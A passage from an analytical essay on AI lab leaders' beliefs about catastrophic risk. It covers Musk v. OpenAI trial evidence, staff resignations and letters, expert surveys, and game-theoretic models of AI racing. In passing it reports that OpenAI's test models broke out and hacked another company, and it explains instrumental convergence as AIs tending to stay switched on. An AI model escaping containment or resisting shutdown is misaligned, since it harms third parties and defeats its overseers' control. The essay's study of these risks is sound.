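They then wrote that they had not been able to trust Altman's judgement fully during the talks because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Finally, they criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for failing to press the question of control because they thought their shares were good enough.

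Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

This exchange is the best evidence in the case about the founders' motives. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to the two people best placed to contradict them, risked losing their largest donor, and admitted something that made them look bad. The email has since been useful to both sides because it criticises both Musk and Altman. But it is better evidence of Sutskever's and Brockman's beliefs than of Musk's or Altman's, since Sutskever and Brockman were only inferring what the other two wanted.

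KTVU's *Live updates* quotes Altman as testifying that the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and that Musk said something like "maybe control should just pass to my children". Altman called it a "particularly hair-raising moment". OpenAI made a similar claim in its January post. Both accounts come from the defendants, more than eight years after the conversation. By Altman's account, Musk also said he hadn't thought about it much.

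### Brockman in court and in his journal

Brockman told the jury that Musk rejected the others' plan for dividing the shares at a 2017 meeting. According to LBC, he testified that Musk said "I decline", picked up a painting of Sutskever's and stormed out, saying he would withhold new funding until they settled the matter. Brockman thought Musk was going to hit him. AFP's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* attributes Musk's anger to the others' refusal to give him absolute control. The two versions are compatible, because a majority of the shares would have given Musk control, but they make it hard to tell whether the men were arguing about safety or ownership.

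Brockman explained the refusal as a matter of principle, saying in testimony quoted in *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". He is a defendant with a stake in the company worth about $30 billion, so his account needs independent support. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* provides some. It reported in March 2023, before Musk sued, that Brockman and others had opposed a takeover by Musk.

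The emails suggest that Brockman resisted Musk's control less firmly in 2017 than he made it sound in court. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, sent him notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. Their one non-negotiable demand was a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. But Zilis thought they would accept nearly full control by Musk for the first two or three years if he spent 5 to 10 hours a week on the company. In September the two said they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control, while Altman "stood his ground".

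Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal through the lawsuit, and both sides have quoted from it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited a 2017 entry when she let the case go to trial, according to The Republic. In it, Brockman wrote that perhaps they should switch to a for-profit and that "making the money for us sounds great and all". Reports differ on the wording of another entry, from August 2017, about reaching a billion dollars. According to KTVU's live notes, he wrote that this was their only chance to get out from Musk, and that financially it would take him to a billion. gentic.news, an aggregator, quotes him as asking, "what will take me to $1B?" In both versions he was thinking about getting very rich, but we can't tell from either how much weight he gave it. He testified that the mission always came first and that he only wanted fair pay.

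Brockman's entries from November 2017 are mostly about honesty. Musk's lawyers quoted him as writing that if they became a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI published more of the passage and argued that Brockman was explaining why they must not promise Musk to remain a non-profit, a promise they never made. The longer text supports this reading, since it begins with Brockman writing that they cannot say they are committed. Another line is harder for OpenAI to explain. In it, Brockman predicts that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that this preference was no secret, but if so, it is hard to see why Brockman wrote "correctly".

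The published November extracts include moral scruples, such as Brockman's view that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk, but no argument that a for-profit would build AGI more safely. Brockman and Sutskever preferred a B-corp because they doubted that a charity could raise billions, and they seem to have assumed that OpenAI should be the one to build AGI.

Brockman also questioned Musk's sincerity. Musk would not risk his personal fortune on OpenAI because he was saving it for Mars. If Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?" The question is a good one, but Musk could have sincerely believed in both causes. According to Brockman's notes, Musk had also supplied about 70% of OpenAI's cash.

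### The "jackass" episode

In February 2018 Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving to build AGI at Tesla. Josh Achiam, then a young safety researcher and now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk wanted to move very fast because he feared what someone else would do with AGI if they got it first. Achiam told him in front of the staff that racing was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. According to Achiam, Dario Amodei, then also at OpenAI, later gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

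Brockman gave a similar account of the meeting. He recalled Musk saying that he would not work on safety because catching up mattered most, and that there was no purpose if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". The reasoning is that a careful company has no influence if a careless one wins, so it must catch up before it can be careful. But each company can reason this way about the others, and if they all do, none of them will be careful.

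Both men were recalling a meeting from eight years earlier, and both profit if OpenAI does well. Musk's lawyer established that Achiam's stake is worth more than $50 million. In KTVU's account of the cross-examination, the lawyer also asked about managers who push people hard, but did not deny the insult. Inventing the trophy would also have been risky for Achiam, because Amodei now runs a competitor and could have contradicted him. The emails confirm only part of the story. On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and the next day that only Tesla could hope to compete, but neither email mentions safety.

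If the testimony is accurate, Musk feared what others would do with AGI and concluded that safety work could wait. This would be the clearest case in the trial of fear about AI making a leader less careful.

### Fear or ambition?

The founders may have sincerely feared that one person would control AGI, or they may have wanted control themselves and talked about safety to get it. A founder who sincerely feared this should object to anyone having that much power, including himself, and accept some loss to prevent it, while one who only wanted control should object only when the power would go to somebody else.

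Much of the evidence fits both sincere concern about AI and self-interest. Altman could have wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first out of worry or ambition. Musk may have demanded initial control because he was terrified of DeepMind and trusted himself, or simply because he liked to be in charge. When Altman declared his enthusiasm for the non-profit, he was supporting a structure that nobody would own, but that might also keep Musk donating without making Musk his boss.

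The founders' idealistic language was partly strategic. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must put more effort into safety and must not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". Musk had said during the September call that they must not lose the moral high ground. The plan alone does not show whether they wanted safe AI or only the reputation for wanting it.

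In Musk's case, most of the evidence that separates the two readings points to ambition. According to the "Honest Thoughts" email, he said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so everyone would know he was in charge. He founded xAI as a for-profit in 2023, and he conceded in court that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk. Although he feared one person controlling AGI, he doesn't seem to have worried about having that control himself. None of this shows that his fear of AI was false, since he may have thought he had to compete with people he trusted even less.

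Altman's beliefs are harder to judge. He testified that nobody should control AGI, however good their intentions, which roughly matches what he wrote in 2015. But as a defendant accused of seizing a charity, he had a motive to say so, and he had wanted to be chief executive himself. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty, citing directors who had dismissed him in November 2023 and, on safety review, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. That is a reason to be wary of his testimony, but it is little help in working out what he expects from AI.

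The best evidence of sincere fear is that Sutskever and Brockman challenged both candidates for the top job and lost Musk's support. But they also had selfish reasons to refuse his terms. Zilis's notes suggest that each would have received little more than a tenth of Musk's stake. If KTVU's wording of the August entry is right, Brockman also connected getting away from Musk with making a billion dollars.

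Both readings can also be true of the same person. Anyone who believes AGI will give its owner power over the world has an unusually strong reason to keep it from a rival and an equally strong reason to want it for themselves.

Still, the fear of creating a dictator probably made a difference in September 2017. By their own account, Brockman and Sutskever were considering a final commitment to Musk when they realised that they had not thought seriously about what success would mean. Founders of an ordinary software company might have disliked Musk's terms just as much, but they would have had no reason to fear creating a dictator. Because Brockman and Sutskever did, Musk did not get the power to overrule everyone else at OpenAI.

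## What staff accounts and surveys add

The most revealing emails in the Musk case date from 2015 to 2018. The labs' employees are the closest witnesses to what their leaders believe now, and some say their bosses are more afraid than they admit.

### Do leaders say more in private?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In posts at the time, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

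Coxon was well placed to hear how researchers talk. He told WIRED that "endgame" and "crunch time" were literal quotes from colleagues at Anthropic, who thought the next year or two would decide humanity's fate. His account is weaker evidence of what chief executives think, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the quoted posts don't name any executive or repeat anything one said in private.

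His claim also fits some leaders better than others. Amodei has made his 25% estimate public, so nobody can fairly accuse him of hiding his fear. Altman has said much less about extinction in recent years, so he could still fear it privately. But Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which suggests that they worry too little rather than in secret. The founders' early emails don't show a stronger fear of extinction than Altman's 2015 blog post did. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had publicly given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

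People aren't always candid in private either. At a company that prides itself on taking the danger of AI seriously, someone may tell colleagues that it is crunch time to show commitment or to keep a tired team working.

### Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue its makers' goals), publicly replied to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He also said that current models do not threaten extinction and that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...".

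Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is better evidence than his 10% estimate. His job is to know how alignment research is going, and a company about to sell shares gains little from an admission that its safety problem is unsolved. The estimate also depends on how fast AI improves, what governments do and whether a hostile system could kill everyone, and he has no special insight into most of these. Prospect makes a broader version of this complaint, quoting the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where industry insiders are believed too readily and critics are labelled sceptics. It is also unclear from Hubinger's use of "we" how many colleagues agree with him, or whether Amodei does.

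In a CNN interview quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He also recalled Coxon calling Anthropic the most responsible company. Coxon may have said so elsewhere, but in his posts he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

Amodei declined to give a single probability. He said there was some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high", and that it was more useful to think of two paths. On the right path the danger is very low, and on the wrong one it could be higher than 10%. This is a sensible way to break down the problem, but the two paths still add up to one overall risk:

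P(disaster) = q × P(disaster on the right path) + (1 − q) × P(disaster on the wrong path)

Here q is the chance that the world takes the right path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. The overall risk is then about 6% if q is 90%, and 21% if q is 50%. Most of the disagreement could be about q, and Amodei did not give his estimate of it. A leader who overestimates his own influence over the industry will tend to overestimate q as well.

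In the same answer, Amodei warned that if "we go too slow", the wrong people will end up in charge of the technology, which would make disaster much more likely. Coxon had described the same reasoning from inside the company, but more critically. He wrote that Anthropic's people understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", and called this a "hubristic gamble". These separate accounts of a case for benevolent preemption, from an employee and the chief executive, are better evidence that the argument matters at Anthropic than anything in Amodei's 2024 essay.

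Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, so his account is not evidence that the argument has distorted a decision. He worried that the company would have to cut corners in future, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping justify pushing ahead. If he is right about the paranoia, Anthropic's staff overestimate how much more dangerous the world would be if a rival won. But he was comparing their fear with his own view of the rivals, and he had worked at only one of them.

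### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its test models had broken out and hacked another company. Two days after the letter was published, Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names. The signatories came from nearly a dozen firms and included Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders, Ilya Sutskever, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence lab.

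*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". Its signers ask only that the US government support international work on technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to pause, or to slow work on today's models, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* notes. Fortune (2026) called the wording "careful and slightly vague".

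People who disagree with each other can sign the same letter when its wording is vague. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment to his signature that the world was in a "deadly race" and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Another signer, Laura Weidinger, compared AI to electricity and asked companies to introduce it more carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concluded that many lab employees are "terrified" of what might happen next, which fits Gao's comment much better than Weidinger's.

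The letter is good evidence that many more people worry about losing control of AI than the few who have quit. It doesn't show how common the concern is, because its 1,293 signatories are a small part of the workforce at companies that include Google and Meta, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious or been too busy to respond. Signing also took little courage at some of the companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic praised the letter and that OpenAI told CNN it agreed with potentially pacing development.

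The signatures are even weaker evidence of what chief executives believe. A Meta researcher's signature is no evidence of what Zuckerberg thinks. Amodei signed, but so could someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, someone who put it at 50%, or an executive who mainly wanted rules that would bind his competitors. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, reports that Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. Amodei's signature therefore committed him to nothing new. On the day the letter came out, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could harden itself against new capabilities. That reason for slowing down doesn't require any belief about extinction.

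The signers also explain their employers' conduct in a way that has little to do with anyone's beliefs. They write that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If that pressure is strong enough, replacing a frightened chief executive with a calm one would change very little. But a leader who wants to race could use the same pressure as an excuse, and we can't tell from the letter whether a leader is constrained by it or only claims to be.

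### What the surveys measured

Surveys avoid one weakness of letters and resignations, because researchers choose whom to ask. Researchers can also ask everyone the same question. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. About one in ten replied, and two thirds of the 111 respondents were academics.

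Field asked experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can take a risk seriously and still think that others exaggerate it. But a newspaper that reported only one of the figures could make experts seem either worried or unworried, depending on which it chose.

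On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. People in industry appear to be the least worried, but this is only weak evidence against Coxon. "Industry" here means engineers and researchers at any company. The published averages also fit groups of only about 14 people in industry and 7 in safety research, so one or two different replies could have changed them noticeably.

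Field's main finding is that the least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety. He asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. In his table, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which doesn't match the statement in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it. He suggests that people who want to communicate the danger start by explaining the basic concepts.

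That advice assumes that learning the concepts makes people worry. But the link could equally arise because worried people read about AI safety, or because people who find the arguments weak stop reading early. Field's sampling may also have strengthened the link, because he recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety. He also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology, and asked for their views before and after. This is the right way to test whether arguments change minds, but with at most about 28 readers per text, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

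Some of the best-informed people disagree too, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses AI models to break down arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. It compares Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanently controlling superintelligence is impossible. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. If leaders differ in the same way, evidence could in principle settle some of their disputes. Koçak and colleagues warn that they analysed what speakers said, which may not match how they reason in private.

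The largest survey that Field cites, by the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of NeurIPS authors. Field reports that roughly 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not unusual among researchers, though Field warns that views have shifted so quickly that results only a few years old may no longer hold. A sample of conference authors is also weak evidence about the handful of people who run the labs, who would be hard to survey because nobody could plausibly promise anonymity to the heads of five companies.

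### Who joins, who leaves and who talks

Lab staff are an unusual group even before they are hired. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of rogue AI, while still at school. He later lived in London among "rationalists", a community based online that prizes rigorous reasoning. Three of the six members of his International Mathematical Olympiad team went on to work for AI labs. A man who now leads Anthropic's testing for national security threats went to parties at the house where Coxon lived, and Amodei's current chief of staff once stopped by.

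When people with this much in common agree that AI could kill everyone, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, because they may have learned the idea from the same book and the same friends. The idea could still be right, and their shared background is evidence against the suspicion that employers taught them to say it as marketing. But widespread worry at a lab may reflect who applied for jobs there as much as what they saw once they joined.

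Coxon only partly fits this pattern. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety, and he kept working on pretraining after a friend urged him to stop because it might be dangerous. His alarm seems to have grown as the models improved.

Employees who explain publicly why they left may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom are very afraid of AI, and a tenth of each group quits in a year. If the 10 frightened leavers explain their decisions publicly and the other 90 don't, outsiders will hear only from people who are very afraid, although 90% of the original staff were not. Surveys of current staff could have the opposite bias. If the most frightened people refuse to join or leave early, those who remain will be calmer than the field as a whole, and a survey of them would understate the field's concern.

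Money and contracts affect who speaks. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Most of his former colleagues have more to lose, particularly as both companies prepare to go public. Confidentiality agreements can also keep former employees from giving details. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma may have had specifics he couldn't share, or he may have been describing a general unease. Legal protection for whistleblowers might bring out more detail, but only in the first case.

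These biases make a change of mind more informative than a familiar warning. Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that "for the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). He added that he wasn't sure. Clark had not quit, and if this was his first such doubt, it arose after he joined OpenAI. He is also senior enough to know more than most staff about how the company makes decisions.

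## Formal models of how a belief changes a decision

Economists and philosophers have used formal models to study how a leader with particular fears would act if he reasoned correctly. Employees' accounts of what their leaders seem to fear can't tell us this. The models reduce a decision to a few quantities, such as the value of success and the chance of disaster. Most of the numbers are invented, so the important result is which way a change in belief moves the decision.

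### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose a leader must either launch a powerful AI or give it up for good. Success would be worth U, disaster would cost D, and p is the chance of disaster. Launching is better on average if (1 − p) × U is larger than p × D, which works out as:

p < U / (U + D)

A leader who judges a gamble by its average result should accept any risk of disaster below 50% if he thinks success would be as good as disaster would be bad. The limit rises to about 91% if he thinks success would be ten times as good as disaster would be bad, and falls to about 9% if he thinks disaster would be ten times as bad as success would be good. Each limit follows logically from his values, so critics of a leader who accepts a 90% risk would have to show that he overvalues success, or that a good average result does not entitle him to gamble with other people's lives.

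The formula compares launching with never launching, but most safety decisions are about whether to launch now or later. Suppose another year of work would cut the risk of disaster from 25% to 20%. On average, that year is worth 5% of U + D, because avoiding a disaster both prevents the loss D and secures the success U. This is 10% of U if U equals D, and still 5.5% of U if U is ten times D. A leader who expects a paradise lasting for centuries should therefore wait, because starting it a year late would lose much less than 5% of its value. Utopian beliefs can justify taking a huge risk when the alternative is giving up AI forever, but they are a much weaker reason to launch sooner.

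### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The threshold depends on how good success would be. The economist Charles Jones tried to estimate this with standard economic tools, after seeing developers and investors such as Altman acknowledge both AI's promise and its danger. His findings surprised him, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

Jones (2023) presents two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simpler one, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year, because beyond that point the 1% chance of extinction outweighs the 10% growth. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times average annual consumption, so under this model people should take some risk.

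In Jones's model, how much extinction risk society should accept from AI depends on γ (gamma), a number that is higher when extra wealth loses its value to people faster. If the annual risk is 1% and γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never start using the AI, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures, so the useful result is how much the answer depends on them.

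His other model has a single risk of extinction at the start, followed by the benefits for everyone who survives. It gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. With γ at 2, a year of life with infinite wealth is only a sixth better than a year at today's average American standard of living. Longer lives can justify a larger risk. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones points out that this gain is "in the same units" as extinction, because both change how long people live.

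Amodei's forecast of 150-year lifespans comes close to this doubling. A 25% risk of extinction would be just within Jones's limits for γ at 2 or 3 if AI did halve the death rate, but far outside them if it only made people richer. Amodei's 25% is for things going very badly, which need not mean extinction, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that for someone deciding whether to take such a risk, the forecast about medicine matters much more than the one about wealth.

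Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in one version rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born every year, AI doubles each person's lifespan, and future lives count as much as present ones. The longer lives are then worth a 50% risk of extinction.

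Jones models a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally, and we should not expect a company founder to decide that way. A billionaire already has more money than he can easily spend, so by the model's logic he should be less willing than most people to risk his life for growth, though he may want a longer life as much as anyone. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. He also leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer.

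### Building it before someone worse does

The choice looks different if somebody else would build AI anyway, as the argument for benevolent preemption assumes. We can check that argument with invented numbers. Suppose a founder believes that if he stays out, there is a 90% chance that a rival builds AGI, with a 30% risk of disaster. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 30% = 27%. If he joins, someone will certainly build it, and he has an even chance of getting there first. He puts his own risk at 10%, so the overall risk is:

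0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

Joining seems to lower the overall risk by seven percentage points. But if his own AI would carry a 25% risk, joining raises the overall risk to 27.5%, slightly higher than if he stayed out. Joining leaves the overall risk unchanged if his AI's risk is 24%. He could therefore be right that he is more careful than his rival and still make things worse, because joining removes the 10% chance that nobody builds AGI.

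Racing can also make both companies less careful. If it adds ten percentage points to each company's risk, the founder's rises to 20% and the rival's to 40%, for an overall risk of 30%. With his original estimates, an increase of more than seven points cancels the gain. An honest founder could easily miss an effect of that size, and motivated reasoning would make that more likely.

The argument is stronger if joining makes the rival safer. If the founder's example or the researchers he trains cut the rival's risk from 30% to 20%, the overall risk falls to 15%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2026 paper by the finance researcher David Tan, attributes a version of this reasoning to Amodei, who by Tan's account wants Anthropic at the frontier so that it can influence the industry's safety standards. We can check whether competitors respond this way by looking at what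 they do, but it is much harder to check a founder's estimate of his own company's risk before anyone has built AGI.

### Who founds a lab

Even if nobody who considers founding a lab is biased, the people who go ahead will tend to be too optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose five people could each start the same project. Each wants only what is best for everyone, and will start the project if he thinks its value is positive. Its true value is −1, so nobody should start it. Each person estimates that value with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

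Any one person acts only if his error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N people acts is:

1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

A group of five people has a 58% chance of starting a harmful project, and a group of 20 has a 97% chance, even though each person usually judges the project correctly. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

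By the same reasoning, among the people who could have started an AI lab, those who thought most highly of the idea were more likely to do it. Founders' confidence is therefore poor evidence that starting a lab was a good idea. It is also poor evidence of greed or self-deception, since the five people in the example are neither greedy nor self-deceived.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision of this kind. In 1939 he realised that uranium might produce a chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues write that he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. They don't claim he was wrong to speak up, but his case shows how fear of a rival can lead one well-meaning person to make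 a decision for everyone.

The model fits AI labs imperfectly. In the example, the project has the same value whoever starts it, but founders usually think their lab will be good because they will run it. The five errors are also independent, whereas founders who have read the same books may make the same mistake. Starting a lab is also a different decision once another exists. The curse applies best to the first company to do something new, such as releasing a dangerous capability that the others have held back.

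Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which makes people in this position less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, defer to the group, or discount their own estimate because others with similar information decided against acting. In one version of the model, where the project's value is also uncertain, the best rule for two people is for each to act only if their own estimate of that value is above 0.54. For four people, the threshold rises to 1.

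The curse can also block a good plan that needs everyone's agreement. If five labs could make the world safer by pausing together, and each had a 16% chance of wrongly judging the pause harmful, there would again be a 58% chance that at least one refused. In this case, conformity would mean joining the pause despite private doubts.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a fair objection to deferring to the majority on everything, but it is weaker for a decision that could kill everyone, because good projects elsewhere can't make up for a wrong choice there.

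### Racing and the cost of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Unlike the people in the unilateralist's example, the teams have a reason to hurry, and safety precautions slow them down. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

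Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how skilled any team is, cutting safety a little gives a team a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster if it wins. For n teams, the two effects balance at:

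s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With μ at 1 and enmity at 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero. When two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leading team cuts safety to stay ahead when its rival is close behind.

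A leader's beliefs affect his enmity, meaning how bad he thinks it would be for a rival to win. OpenAI's founders feared in 2017 that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and anyone who expects that will sacrifice a lot of safety to prevent it. But a chief executive who only expects to lose a fortune if a rival wins also has high enmity, and the model predicts that both will behave the same way.

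### When a shared disaster stops mattering

One might expect that a bad enough disaster would make any sane leader stop. Tan argues that it might not, because the disaster would hit him whether or not he was the one who caused it. In his model, two players can deploy AGI, which works safely with probability π. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, wins a prize V. The other gets nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both lose D. On average they receive:

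First: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Second: −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be safe, the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and a disaster costs each player 1,000. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and coming second is worth −200. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, although both would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", and shows that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

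The result depends on strong assumptions. The players are identical, the winner takes everything and a disaster hurts both equally. Most importantly, if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same level of risk, so restraint doesn't reduce the risk. If one player's restraint could instead lead the rival to hold back too, both would get zero. With the numbers above, restraint is then the better choice if the chance of the rival following exceeds 35%. If the loss from a disaster is 10,000 instead of 1,000, that threshold falls to 3.5%. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal to a leader's decision unless he is almost certain that his rival will go ahead.

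Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result by modelling the choice before the race begins. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate. Finishing first is worth A and finishing second is worth B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the careful country still finishes first with probability x. Mutual restraint is stable if:

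(0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%. If both countries are careful, each expects 60. A country that accelerates while the other is careful expects 84 − c, so it gains from breaking the agreement only if c is below 24. But if its rival is already accelerating, a country expects 60 − c from accelerating and 36 − c from being careful. It should then accelerate however large c is, because it bears c either way.

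The two models therefore agree about what to do when a rival is already racing, but Tan says that his model describes a race under way and that Abraham and colleagues' model describes the choice beforehand. In Abraham and colleagues' model, fear of disaster can make leaders more careful, provided they trust each other enough. With the same numbers, a country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is greater than 24/c. That threshold is 50% if c is 48 and 10% if c is 240. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also suggests that adding existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

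Abraham and colleagues think such cooperation would need ways to verify what each side is doing. Learning that a rival is keeping its promise makes restraint safer. Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous concerns a different kind of information, such as learning that a rival has nearly caught up, which makes restraint harder.

### How fear can make a leader hurry

Fear of disaster pushes a leader the other way if he thinks his own AI would be safer than his rival's. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy first the "saviour premium":

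D × (π_self − π_rival)

Here π_self and π_rival are the leader's estimates of the chance of a safe outcome from his own AI and from his rival's. If he puts the risk of disaster at 10% for his own AI and 30% for his rival's, and a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the premium is 200. That is twice the prize of 100 in the earlier example, and he would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. If he comes to think a disaster would be twice as bad, the premium doubles.

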